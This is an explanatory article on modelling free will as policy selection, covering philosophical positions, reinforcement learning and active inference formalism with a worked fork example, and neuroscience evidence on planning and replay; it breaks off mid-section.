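# Free will and agency as policy selection in a physical world

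## What does it mean to model free will as policy selection?

Free will is the control over their own actions that people ordinarily take themselves to have. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) begins its history with Plato and Aristotle. Much of the interest comes from the link to responsibility. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines free will as whatever control a person needs to deserve blame or praise for an action. The difficulty is that people are also physical objects, whose parts follow physical laws.

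Some philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists argue that free will is a real pattern at the level of the whole agent, and they model it as policy selection. A system estimates what each of several courses of action would lead to, then compares these estimates to choose one. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act to gain reward, where it means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

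### One choice, two descriptions

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List uses his own choice of tea over coffee one morning as an example. We can describe any such choice physically, as an enormous number of particles in a body and a kitchen interacting until a hand closes around a tin of tea. We can also describe it psychologically, as a person who likes both drinks, remembers sleeping badly after yesterday's coffee, and decides on tea. The physical description includes no liking or deciding, and the person makes the decision knowing almost nothing about the particles.

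A system's micro-state is its complete physical state at one time, down to its smallest parts. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix every later state. Waller (2019), in *Free Will*, illustrates it with an imaginary universe that restarts repeatedly from the same conditions under the same laws. Each time, a woman named Jill decides at the same moment to steal a necklace. She might have left it alone if something earlier had been different, such as the reasons she considered, so determinism does not mean that she would steal the necklace whatever she thought about it.

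An agent-level state describes an agent and its situation in terms of beliefs, goals, options and surroundings. For example, the drinker wants something hot, believes there is tea in the cupboard, and can reach both tins. A coarse-graining is a rule that assigns each micro-state to one higher-level state and so discards detail. Temperature is the standard example, since a great many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. Coarse-grainings are easy to define, but most are useless. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) classes the extreme case, a rule that assigns every micro-state to the same higher-level state, as degenerate. Carroll and Parola (2024) point out in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that discarding information about the micro-state usually ruins prediction. When prediction still works, that is a substantial fact about the system, and they think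 it justifies calling the coarse-grained pattern "real".

Supervenience and multiple realisability describe how the levels fit together. Supervenience means that there can be no difference at the higher level without some difference at the physical level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a perfect forgery, which matches the original painting particle for particle and so must also match it in the arrangement of colours on the canvas. Multiple realisability means that many different physical states can realise the same higher-level state. List's example is wanting chocolate and believing that there is some in the kitchen, which plausibly corresponds to different patterns of neurons on different occasions. The drinker's micro-state therefore determines what she wants, but she could want the same thing in a vast number of other micro-states.

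Indeterminism does not by itself give a person control over a choice, although it might be one ingredient of control. List describes a photon, a particle of light, meeting a half-transparent mirror. It has an even chance of passing through or bouncing back, and on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics nothing in the history of the universe determines which. If a detector behind the mirror picked the drink, tea if the photon passes and coffee if it does not, the outcome would not be predetermined, but the drinker would have less control over it than before. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed List for his podcast, goes further and holds that free will has nothing to do with whether the laws of physics are deterministic. Physicists have not settled whether they are. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics restore determinism through hidden variables, and physicists have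 yet to reconcile the theory with general relativity.

### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) gives three conditions for having free will, which he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient, "perhaps with some fine-tuning". The bearer of free will must have intentional agency, meaning that it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that it could take different courses of action. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

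Critics object to each condition on grounds they take to be scientific. The objection to intentional agency is what List calls radical materialism, the view that goals and beliefs belong to a folk psychology that a mature neuroscience will replace, much as chemistry replaced alchemy. Patricia and Paul Churchland gave this view its best-known academic defence.

The objection to alternative possibilities, by far the most widely discussed, comes from determinism. If the state of the universe at the Big Bang fixed everything afterwards, then it fixed the choice of tea. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is that under determinism our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither of these is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. List's reply depends on his notion of agential possibility, under which any course of action consistent with the agent-level state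 is possible.

Causal control is challenged by epiphenomenalism, the idea that conscious intentions are a by-product of the brain processes that cause action. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument offers theoretical support, holding that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for a mental one. Experimental support comes from Benjamin Libet and his colleagues, who in 1983 detected preparatory brain activity before their subjects were aware of any intention to move. Critics doubt that the arbitrary movements in such experiments are good models of free action, and the activity may be a random fluctuation that precedes a decision rather than the decision itself.

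The conditions work as a checklist because a system can meet one and fail another. A water bottle, List's example in the conversation with Carroll, is not an agent. A tossed coin may have two open outcomes, but it has no goals. A patient whose leg jumps under the doctor's hammer is an agent, but her intentions did not move the leg. The checklist also matches distinctions that courts already draw, such as between someone who plans a crime and someone who does harm while sleepwalking. It leaves out two much stronger demands that sceptics sometimes make: the power to override the laws of nature, and control over everything that ever shaped one's character. List considers both demands impossible to meet and irrelevant to what a judge wants to know. This is a reasonable account of legal practice, but sceptics question whether that practice is justified.

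### The main positions

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. The Stoic Chrysippus defended a form of it, arguing that actions are up to you when they result from your own choices and not from outside compulsion. List distinguishes two conventional routes for a modern compatibilist. One requires only that people endorse what they do, not that they could have done otherwise. The other keeps the phrase "she could have had coffee" but takes it to mean "she would have had coffee if she had wanted it". List thinks both routes weaken the idea of free will, because most people mean that coffee was an option at the time, with things just as they were.

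Libertarianism, which here is unrelated to politics, holds that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. On one common version, a person's beliefs, desires and reasons cause her free decisions without making them inevitable. Libertarians must then explain why a decision that could have gone either way is more than luck. The libertarian Robert Kane acknowledges this problem.

Sceptics hold that nobody has free will. Hard determinists believe this because they think determinism is true, and hard incompatibilists because they think indeterminism would not help either. Their disagreement with compatibilists is partly about what "free will" means. In *Free Will*, Derk Pereboom (2022) distinguishes the ability to refrain from what one does from the ability to act without being determined by causes beyond one's control, and he suggests that an agent might have either one without the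 other. Showing that people have the first ability will therefore not persuade someone who thinks free will requires the second.

Emergentism answers a different question, how wholes relate to their parts, so it can be combined with the positions above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes an emergent feature as one that depends on smaller constituents but has some autonomy from them. An emergentist about free will holds that choosing is emergent in this sense.

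The important distinction is between weak and strong emergence, and it usually depends on whether a feature can be derived from the physics. A weakly emergent feature can be, in principle, even if nobody could carry out the derivation. Carroll and Parola give a test that does not depend on whether anyone finds the feature surprising. The test compares two calculations that start from the same micro-state. One applies the physical laws for a while and then coarse-grains the result. The other coarse-grains first and then applies the higher-level laws for the same length of time. If both give the same higher-level state, at least approximately, the higher-level theory emerges weakly from the lower one.

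Strong emergence is the view that no such derivation exists. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) uses the philosopher David Chalmers's definition, in which truths about a strongly emergent phenomenon "are not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. Carroll and Parola argue that if consciousness were strongly emergent, quantum field theory's predictions would have to fail for the electrons in a brain, and nobody has a good idea of what the corrected theory would look like. They allow that this is conceivable, so their argument does not refute strong emergence, but defenders of the view have to say where the physics goes wrong.

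List's view is hard to classify under these definitions. He accepts supervenience and takes everything to result from physical processes, which makes him a weak emergentist if the test is consistency with physicalism. But he also argues that psychological concepts do not in general translate into physical ones, which sounds closer to strong emergence. His case for treating choice as real does not depend on which kind of emergentist he is. He argues that our best explanations of human behaviour depict people as agents who choose between options, and that no rival explanation can replace them. In his view, we are provisionally entitled to believe in something if science cannot do without it and nothing else in science conflicts with it. He compares the sceptic to someone who looks for unemployment in quantum mechanics and, finding none, concludes that there is none. One could object that a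 description can be useful without being true. Much then depends on whether choice is consistent with the rest of science, as nobody doubts unemployment is.

Most professional philosophers accept or lean towards compatibilism. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. The question on free will received answers from 1,758 people, of whom 59.16% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.83% libertarianism and 11.21% no free will. A separate comparison with the 2009 survey, based on a different pool of respondents, shows compatibilism rising from 59.08% to 62.81% and the other two positions each falling slightly. Emergentism was not among the options. List calls his view "compatibilist libertarianism", which would count as a combination of positions, an answer that 2.16% accepted.

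People outside philosophy give different answers about determinism and moral responsibility depending on what they are asked. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a deterministic universe and asked whether anyone in it could be morally responsible, and 86% of participants said no. When the question was instead about a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72% held him responsible. Researchers still disagree about which answer reflects what people really think, so both sides should use some caution when appealing to the ordinary meaning of "free will".

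### Simulating, describing and being a free choice

To say that policy selection "models" free will can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that a machine or a calculation can simulate choice. This is easy to establish. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets out one recipe. The agent forms a representation of its situation and makes a copy of it for each available action. In each copy it models itself performing that action and assigns probabilities to the outcomes. It then works out an expected utility, the average worth of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

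E(tea) = Σ p(outcome, given tea) × U(outcome)

The agent does the same for coffee and performs whichever action scores higher. The paper places its agents in a deterministic universe, so this procedure does not require physics to be indeterministic. However, the alternatives are copies inside the agent's model, and an agent may represent an option that it could not really take.

A bolder claim is that policy selection describes what actual choosers do. This claim is empirical and can be true to different degrees. A utility calculation might match people's decision process step by step, only predict which drink they take, or do neither. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* treats reliably performing the action with the highest expected utility as a necessary condition of agency. That is too strict as a description of people, because someone who knows that coffee will ruin her night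 and drinks it anyway has still made a choice. List, by contrast, allows that agents choose between options without always choosing rationally.

The boldest claim is that free will is policy selection, so anything that selects policies in the right way has free will. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes this view. It describes an agent that treats itself as part of the universe it predicts, plans ahead within its predictive model, and takes the action that leads to the outcome it values most. According to the paper, such an agent embodies free will as the philosopher Daniel Dennett understood it, an evolved capacity for rational deliberation and control. The mathematics shows that an agent can plan inside a lawful universe, but it cannot show that Dennett's account of free will is right, which libertarians and sceptics dispute. A hard incompatibilist could accept the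 simulation, agree that human brains work the same way, and still deny that anyone is free.

List's conditions help show what an argument for this last claim must establish. A policy selector has a model of the world and a ranking of outcomes, but the argument must show that these amount to beliefs and desires. The selector also has a list of actions, and the argument must explain in what sense it could have performed the ones it rejected. Causal control requires its comparison of these actions to affect its behaviour. A program that calculated the value of tea and of coffee, and then acted on a random number, would have compared its options without controlling what it did.

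## How does reinforcement learning describe a choice?

In reinforcement learning, a choice is one step in a repeating cycle. An agent in some state takes an action, and its surroundings respond with a reward and a new state. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Each part of this cycle has an exact definition, so we can calculate what an agent will do and see which part of the calculation corresponds to choosing.

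### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical form of such a problem is the Markov decision process. For example, a machine arrives at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a charging point, which gives a reward of 1.0 and ends the run. The right branch leads to a door that is open half the time. If the door is open, the machine goes through on its next step and collects a reward of 1.5. If it is shut, the run ends with no reward.

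The machine has four possible states: at the fork, at an open door, at a shut door, and at the end of the run. These are agent-level states, since many micro-states count as being "at the fork". The actions at the fork are left and right. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Here, p(open door | fork, right) = 0.5. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this loses no generality, because a modeller can define the state to include as much of the past as necessary.

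The reward R(s, a) is a number that measures how good the immediate result of an action is. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the discounted total is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The fork machine uses γ = 0.8, which is equivalent to assuming a 20% chance that everything stops before the next step. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. If γ is 1 and the agent can always reach its goal eventually, every action has the same value, so the agent can't use the values to decide which way to go.

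The symbol for a policy is π(a | s). The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the reward expected from the next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The equation averages over the actions the policy might pick and the states that might follow. The part in square brackets is the value of a single action, usually written Q(s, a). At the fork:

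Q(fork, left) = 1.0

Q(fork, right) = 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.6

For the best possible policy, the highest action value takes the place of the average over actions:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

This gives the fork a value of 1.0. In larger problems, an algorithm can start from arbitrary guesses and repeatedly apply the equation to every state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.8, ten passes reduce it to about a tenth.

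The calculation depends on the reward function, which a designer normally supplies. Many researchers accept the "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of reward. *Reinforcement Learning* comments that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", a caveat that matters when applying the formalism to people.

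### From values to actions

Values do not yet determine what the machine does. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value, which at the fork is left. A softmax policy gives every action some chance but favours those with higher values:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the values affect the choice. Near zero the policy is almost greedy, and at high temperatures it is almost uniform. With τ = 0.2, left gets a weight of exp(5), about 148, and right gets exp(3), about 20, so the machine goes left with probability 148/168, or 0.88. If someone increases the reward behind the door from 1.5 to 3.5, the value of turning right rises to 1.4 and the probability of left falls to 0.12.

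Softmax is more sensitive to differences in value than the simplest alternative, which takes the best action except on a fixed fraction of occasions, when it picks at random. With two options and a fraction of 10%, that rule takes the better option 95% of the time, whether the values are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Softmax also has a theoretical justification, because it is the optimal policy for an agent that maximises expected value plus τ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy here measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are.

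The probabilities in a softmax policy do not require indeterminism. Computers normally produce "random" numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a number called the seed. Suppose the fork machine draws a number between 0 and 1 in this way and turns left if the number is below 0.88. Out of 1,000 seeds, about 880 give left, but the same seed with the same values gives the same turn every time. Control theorists routinely represent random processes this way, as deterministic processes with noise as an extra input.

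The values still affect the choice in these determined runs. When the value of turning right rises from 0.6 to 1.4, about 762 of the 1,000 seeds switch from left to right. The choice made by the tea-or-coffee program that acted on a random number did not depend on values in this way.

### Acting, learning and choosing a policy

The phrase "policy selection" can refer to three activities. The simplest is selecting an action under a policy, as the fork machine does when it draws a number and turns. Its policy stays the same throughout, and a machine with fixed values could select actions forever without learning anything.

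Learning revises the policy. In temporal-difference learning, a common method, the agent compares the value it had stored for an action with what actually followed, and moves the stored value part of the way towards the result:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves a stored value. The softmax probabilities depend on these values, so changing the values also changes the policy. Other methods skip the values and directly adjust the policy's parameters in whichever direction increases reward.

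An algorithm can also compare whole policies before the machine reaches a fork. Policy iteration, for example, starts with some policy, calculates its value in every state, and then builds a new policy that takes the best action according to those values. If it starts with "always turn right", which makes the fork worth 0.6, it calculates that turning left would give 1.0 and switches to left. The next round finds no improvement, so it stops. Each new policy is at least as good as the one before and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure must end with an optimal one.

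A person who reaches for tea this morning selects an action. If a bad night after drinking coffee makes her less inclined to choose it again, she has revised her policy. If she weighs "no coffee after noon" against "coffee whenever I'm tired", she is comparing policies. Arguments about free will are usually about the selection of a particular action, but responsibility may also depend on how the person came to have her policy.

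### Stored values and planning

A machine using model-free control acts on values learned from past reward. With model-based control, it works out the consequences of each action from a model of the world's transition probabilities and rewards. Two machines using these different methods can behave identically at the fork, but the difference appears when a transition probability or reward changes.

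Suppose the charging point on the left loses its power, so turning left now earns no reward. A model-free machine with a learning rate of 0.1 still has a stored value of 1.0 for turning left. After one unrewarded visit, the update gives 1.0 + 0.1 × (0 − 1.0) = 0.9, and the machine still goes left with probability 0.82. It takes five such visits for the stored value to fall below 0.6, the value of turning right. A planner that learns about the power cut changes one number in its model and recalculates. The value of turning left falls to 0 and the probability of going left to 0.05, without any unrewarded visits.

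Psychologists run a similar test on animals, for instance by feeding an animal until it no longer wants the food it has learned to work for. They call the behaviour goal-directed if the animal stops working and habitual if it carries on. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that habits should not be equated with model-free control, because a model-free agent still acts on expected reward, whereas a habit may involve no values at all. They model habit as a process that strengthens whatever action the agent takes often, whether or not it brings a reward. In their simulation, action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did, and after 1,000 trials the two swapped. The value-based part of the agent soon preferred B, but the habit part went on favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some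 time. If they are right, agents sometimes follow a policy without comparing expected results, and policy selection does not describe that behaviour.

An agent that relies on stored values can choose quickly but adapts slowly. An agent that plans with a model makes better use of its experience, but planning takes time, and errors in the model lead to errors in the plan. A model also lets the agent work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, which helps it learn which of its actions led to a reward. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that this kind of reasoning explains why people experience themselves as free.

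### Looking ahead, and when to stop

The most thorough way to plan is to build a tree of possible futures, with a branch for every action and every state that might follow, up to some depth. The machine then takes the first action on the best path. Such trees quickly become unmanageable. With two actions and three possible next states for each, a search ten steps deep has about 60 million paths.

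Planners therefore sample. A rollout is a single imagined future, in which the agent simulates an action, uses its model to predict the next state, simulates another action, and so on. Monte Carlo tree search uses rollouts to decide which parts of the tree deserve more attention. From each state it explores the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here N(s) counts the simulated visits to the state, and N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action there. The first term is larger for actions that have gone well so far, and the second is larger for actions the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new state, it adds that state to the tree, estimates its value with a rollout or a learned value function, and updates the averages along the path to it. AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi at expert level, combines this search with a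 neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.

Thinking can be one of the available actions. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a neural network to find its way through small mazes. At each step it could move in one of four directions or perform a rollout of up to eight imagined moves. Each episode lasted 20 seconds, a move took 400 milliseconds and a rollout took 120, so thinking left less time for moving. The trained network performed rollouts on about 30% of its steps. The rollouts gave the network no new information, but their results fed back into its internal activity, and a promising imagined route made the corresponding moves more likely. The network's policy changed from moment to moment while its learned parameters stayed fixed, which is arguably closer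 to ordinary deliberation than either a fixed policy or slow learning.

Theories of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, give a rule for when to stop deliberating. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the problem as its own Markov decision process, whose states are the agent's beliefs and whose actions are computations. The value of a computation is how much it should improve the final decision, minus a penalty for performing it, and the agent should act as soon as no computation has positive value.

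Suppose the door at the fork follows a timetable in the machine's memory, so the machine can calculate whether the door will be open. If it will be open, turning right is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If not, the machine can still go left for 1.0. Calculating first raises the average value from 1.0 to 1.1, so it is worth doing if the calculation itself lowers the value by less than 0.1. If the reward behind the door were only 1.0, knowing the timetable would never change the decision, and the calculation would be worth nothing.

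Calculating the value of a computation also takes computation, so practical systems learn approximate rules. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) trained policies that can refine their internal picture of a situation in up to eight passes and can stop and act after any of them. The training treats when to stop and which action to take as one decision, so a good result reinforces both. The policies used an average of 3.3 passes across twelve tasks. They earned more reward than the best policy with a fixed number of passes on seven tasks and less on four, so the evidence that they save computation is stronger than the evidence that they make better choices.

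More thinking can also make a choice worse. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that repeatedly improve a plan using a learned model of the world. On one navigation task, the success rate peaked at 57.6% after 11 rounds and fell to 35.6% after 30. The predicted results kept improving because the later rounds found plans that exploited errors in the model, so a rule that stopped planning when predicted progress stalled did not help.

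### Active inference

"Policy selection" is also a technical term in active inference, a rival formalism from neuroscience associated mainly with Karl Friston. A policy there is usually a candidate sequence of actions, such as "right, then forward", whereas in reinforcement learning it is a rule covering every state. Active inference represents the agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations, with no separate reward signal, and a goal is an observation that has high probability under that distribution.

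Active inference puts goals and predictions in the same mathematical form, which can be confusing. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley, 2015) gives the example of an arm that fails to move. If you had only predicted that it would move, you would revise the prediction, but if you had intended it to move, you would push harder. Both responses reduce the same quantity, variational free energy, which measures how badly the agent's beliefs and model fit its observations.

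Choosing between plans requires a score for observations that have not happened yet. This score is the expected free energy. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives its most common form, which for a policy π is:

G(π) = − E[ log P̃(o) ] − E[ KL( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ]

The averages are over the observations o that the agent predicts if it follows π. P̃(o) is the probability of o under the agent's preferences, so the first term, the goal-seeking part or pragmatic value, is lower when the policy leads to preferred observations. The second term, the information-seeking part or epistemic value, compares the agent's beliefs about the hidden state s before and after the observation. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This term is lower when the agent expects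 to learn more.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also derives the scheme from physical assumptions, but divides the score differently, into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the distance between the predicted course of events and the preferred one. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state of the world. The paper uses ambiguity to explain why someone who has lost their keys at night looks first under the streetlight, where they can see whether the keys are there.

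The agent calculates G for each policy and favours those with the lowest scores. *Polyphonic Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual rule as a softmax with a precision parameter, the inverse of a temperature. This is the fork machine's selection rule with −G in place of Q. Standard versions score every possible policy, and four actions over ten steps give more than a million. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) therefore adds a tree search.

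The information-seeking part can change the choice at the fork. Suppose the logarithms of the machine's preferences equal the rewards plus a constant, and the discount is still 0.8. Turning right will reveal whether the door is open. Since the two possibilities are equally likely, learning which is true adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score for turning right. Left scores 1.0 and right scores 0.6 + 0.69 = 1.29, so the machine goes right, even though left has the higher expected reward and the run will end before the machine can use what it learns. If all the rewards were ten times larger, it would go left. The trade-off between reward and information therefore depends on how strong the modeller makes the preferences.

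Reinforcement learning can account for the value of information. Miller and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of either the left or the right arm and a cue at the bottom that shows which. An agent that goes straight to one arm will miss the reward half the time. A reinforcement-learning policy can include the rule "go to the arm the cue indicates", so visiting the cue has a high value in terms of reward alone. A fixed sequence such as "cue, then left" finds the reward no more often than going directly left, because it can't change with what the cue shows. For such a sequence, only the epistemic term makes the cue worth visiting. In a simulation with active inference, the agent visited the cue first in early trials, and after about 20 trials in a stable maze it was confident enough to go straight to the reward.

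Wei makes this point mathematically. When an agent cannot see the whole state, the policy that maximises reward already values information to the extent that it leads to more reward. Expected free energy approximates that policy by scoring plans as if the agent would learn nothing while carrying them out, then adding a bonus for information to compensate. Wei warns that this bonus can distract the agent from its task. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves a related result for agents that know the transition probabilities, infer hidden states exactly, and always pick the best-scoring action. For these agents, the standard scheme maximises reward only when planning one step ahead, while a recursive version in which the agent anticipates its future beliefs does so over any finite number of steps.

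Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the distraction can be serious. They tested a score inspired by expected free energy, which rewarded plans whose predicted outcomes were uncertain. With a world model that could not learn from new observations, the score lowered success on all four tasks, by between 3.5 and 54.7 percentage points at the smaller of two large settings. Uncertainty is only a rough stand-in for information gain, so this is not a direct test of active inference, but it suggests that curiosity helps only an agent that can use what it finds out.

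Reinforcement learning and active inference overlap enough that behaviour alone may not distinguish them. Da Costa and colleagues argue that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. Finding out which description fits a particular agent would also require looking at how it arrives at its actions.

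## Do human and animal brains choose this way?

People and other animals compare options and simulate consequences, at least sometimes. Evidence is weaker for the simplest version of the theory, in which the brain keeps a value for each action and adjusts it a little after every reward. In several recent studies, memory and sheer repetition explain much of the behaviour that researchers used to attribute to stored values.

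### Dopamine and the two-step task

The idea that brains learn values draws heavily on studies of dopamine, a chemical messenger. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a burst when a reward arrives unexpectedly. The burst appears to signal the reward prediction error, the gap between expectation and outcome that drives temporal-difference learning. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how the burst could change behaviour. The neurons release dopamine into the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. There the dopamine strengthens connections that were active just before the reward.

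Dopamine also responds to surprises unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats that were learning to predict neutral cues. The release tracked errors in predicting these cues as well as errors in predicting reward. An animal needs to know which events follow which in order to plan, so dopamine may help it build a model of the world as well as learn values.

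Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a two-step task to test whether people plan or rely on stored values (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*). On each of 201 trials, a person chose between two symbols. Symbol A led to, say, a red screen 70% of the time and a blue one otherwise, and symbol B had the opposite odds. Each screen then offered two more options, whose chances of paying out drifted slowly.

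Suppose you choose A, land unexpectedly on the blue screen, and win. A model-free learner credits A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner instead raises its estimate of the blue screen's value. If that estimate rises by 10 cents, the expected value of B rises by 7 cents and that of A by only 3, because B leads to the blue screen 70% of the time and A only 30%. The planner therefore becomes more likely to switch to B.

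The 17 participants used both model-free and model-based values. In the model that best fitted their choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. Brain scans showed that activity in the lower part of the striatum also reflected both kinds of prediction, although the researchers had expected it to reflect only model-free prediction errors. The model-based influence on this activity was stronger in people whose choices relied more on planning. This is evidence against the idea that a separate model-free system sends its own signal through the striatum.

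The 61% may be too high. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Feher da Silva and Hare explained such tasks to participants with stories about spacecraft or magic carpets. These clearer instructions dramatically reduced the model-free influence, which suggests that some apparently model-free choices came from people who had misunderstood the rules. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) discusses a rival account, in which a habit is a sequence of actions that a planner selects as a single unit. On that account, the repetition in people's choices does not require model-free values.

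People can also learn how much to plan. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, gave 140 students a version with two pairs of spaceships, each pair containing one ship to a red planet and one to a purple planet. Someone who finds treasure on the red planet and is then offered the other pair can use the discovery only by working out which ship goes there. The pair changed on 80% of trials for one group and 20% for the other. Both groups then did 125 identical test trials. The group that had seen more frequent changes relied more on planning, by 0.4 standard deviations, although nobody had told them about the difference.

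### Imagining before acting

Jensen and colleagues trained a network to find its way through mazes, and it learned when to pause and simulate a route. It collected fewer rewards when the researchers shuffled the timing of these simulations but kept their number the same, so its original timing had helped. To see whether people pause at the same moments, the researchers asked 94 volunteers to solve the same mazes online. They estimated each person's thinking time by subtracting the expected delay from seeing the maze and pressing a key from the response time.

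The network matched the general pattern of when people stop to think, but little of the detail. People thought for longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a new route, and the network also paused more at these points. Across individual moves, the correlation between a person's thinking time and the network's probability of pausing was 0.186. Much of this came from distance to the goal, which alone correlated with thinking time at 0.272. Once the researchers controlled for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.070, which is more than chance would produce but corresponds to about half a percent of the variation in thinking times.

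The researchers also compared the imagined routes with recordings from rats. Neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, fire when a rat is at particular places in a maze. When the rat stands still, they sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path, which neuroscientists call replay. In a maze whose walls and "home" location changed between sessions, the replayed paths avoided walls and passed through home more often than expected by chance. The rat's next move was more likely to match the first step of a replayed path if that path reached home than if it did not. This effect was absent on trials where the rat did not know where the reward was.

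A rat that is already about to go the right way might simply replay the right way, so this does not show that replay guides the choice. Jensen and colleagues therefore looked at consecutive replays within a single pause. The third replay was more likely to reach home than the first, as expected if each replay improved the plan. However, they acknowledge that part of the increase could arise because a successful replay makes another less likely.

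Other studies of replay disagree. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* concludes that replay is unlikely to underlie route planning. Its four rats had to choose between a safe path and one with a shock, but very few replays happened at the choice point, and overall they favoured neither path. In people, *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more useful. After the outcome, replay favoured paths that people had visited less in the recent past, which looks more like preserving memories. Replay may therefore sometimes serve planning and sometimes memory.

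Some evidence suggests that people also plan while resting. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, researchers told participants that the rewards had changed and then gave them a break. During the break, participants' brain activity traced the moves they later chose.

Jensen's network could select only whether to simulate another route. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained networks that also select which computation to run. Each "mental action" gets one piece of information from a separate module, such as an estimate of how good a snack is, and slightly reduces the reward. When choosing among three snacks, both the networks and people soon stopped attending to the worst one.

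Chen and colleagues then compared their networks with recordings from the macaque orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that represents the value of options. As a monkey decided between two pictures, activity there alternated between representing the value of one and the value of the other. The networks' internal activity alternated in the same way. Both switched more when the rejected option was worth more and on trials that ended in a mistake, and less when the chosen option was worth more.

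They made a similar comparison with people whose task was to step through a loop of nine objects in their heads and add up the points. When a person started one object earlier, the same pattern of brain activity appeared after a delay, as if the person were going through the objects one at a time. The network showed a matching delay.

These resemblances are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers built some of them in. In the task with the loop, they withheld the scoring rule from the network so that it could not memorise answers and had to step through the objects. In another planning task, they let it examine a location only after the one leading to it. They also adjusted the training to roughly match the noise in the real data. The study shows that a network can learn how much computation to use and that its activity can then resemble a brain's, but it does not rule out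 other mechanisms that would produce the same resemblance.

### Good choices without values

Researchers find signs of comparison in planning tasks, but the evidence is weaker in simpler tasks, where people learn by trial and error which action is rewarded. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven data sets from 594 people. In most of them, participants had to learn which of three keys went with each picture in a set of two to six. With two pictures, people can hold the answers in working memory, which keeps a few items in mind for a short time. With six, a slower process has to help, and researchers had assumed that it was model-free reinforcement learning.

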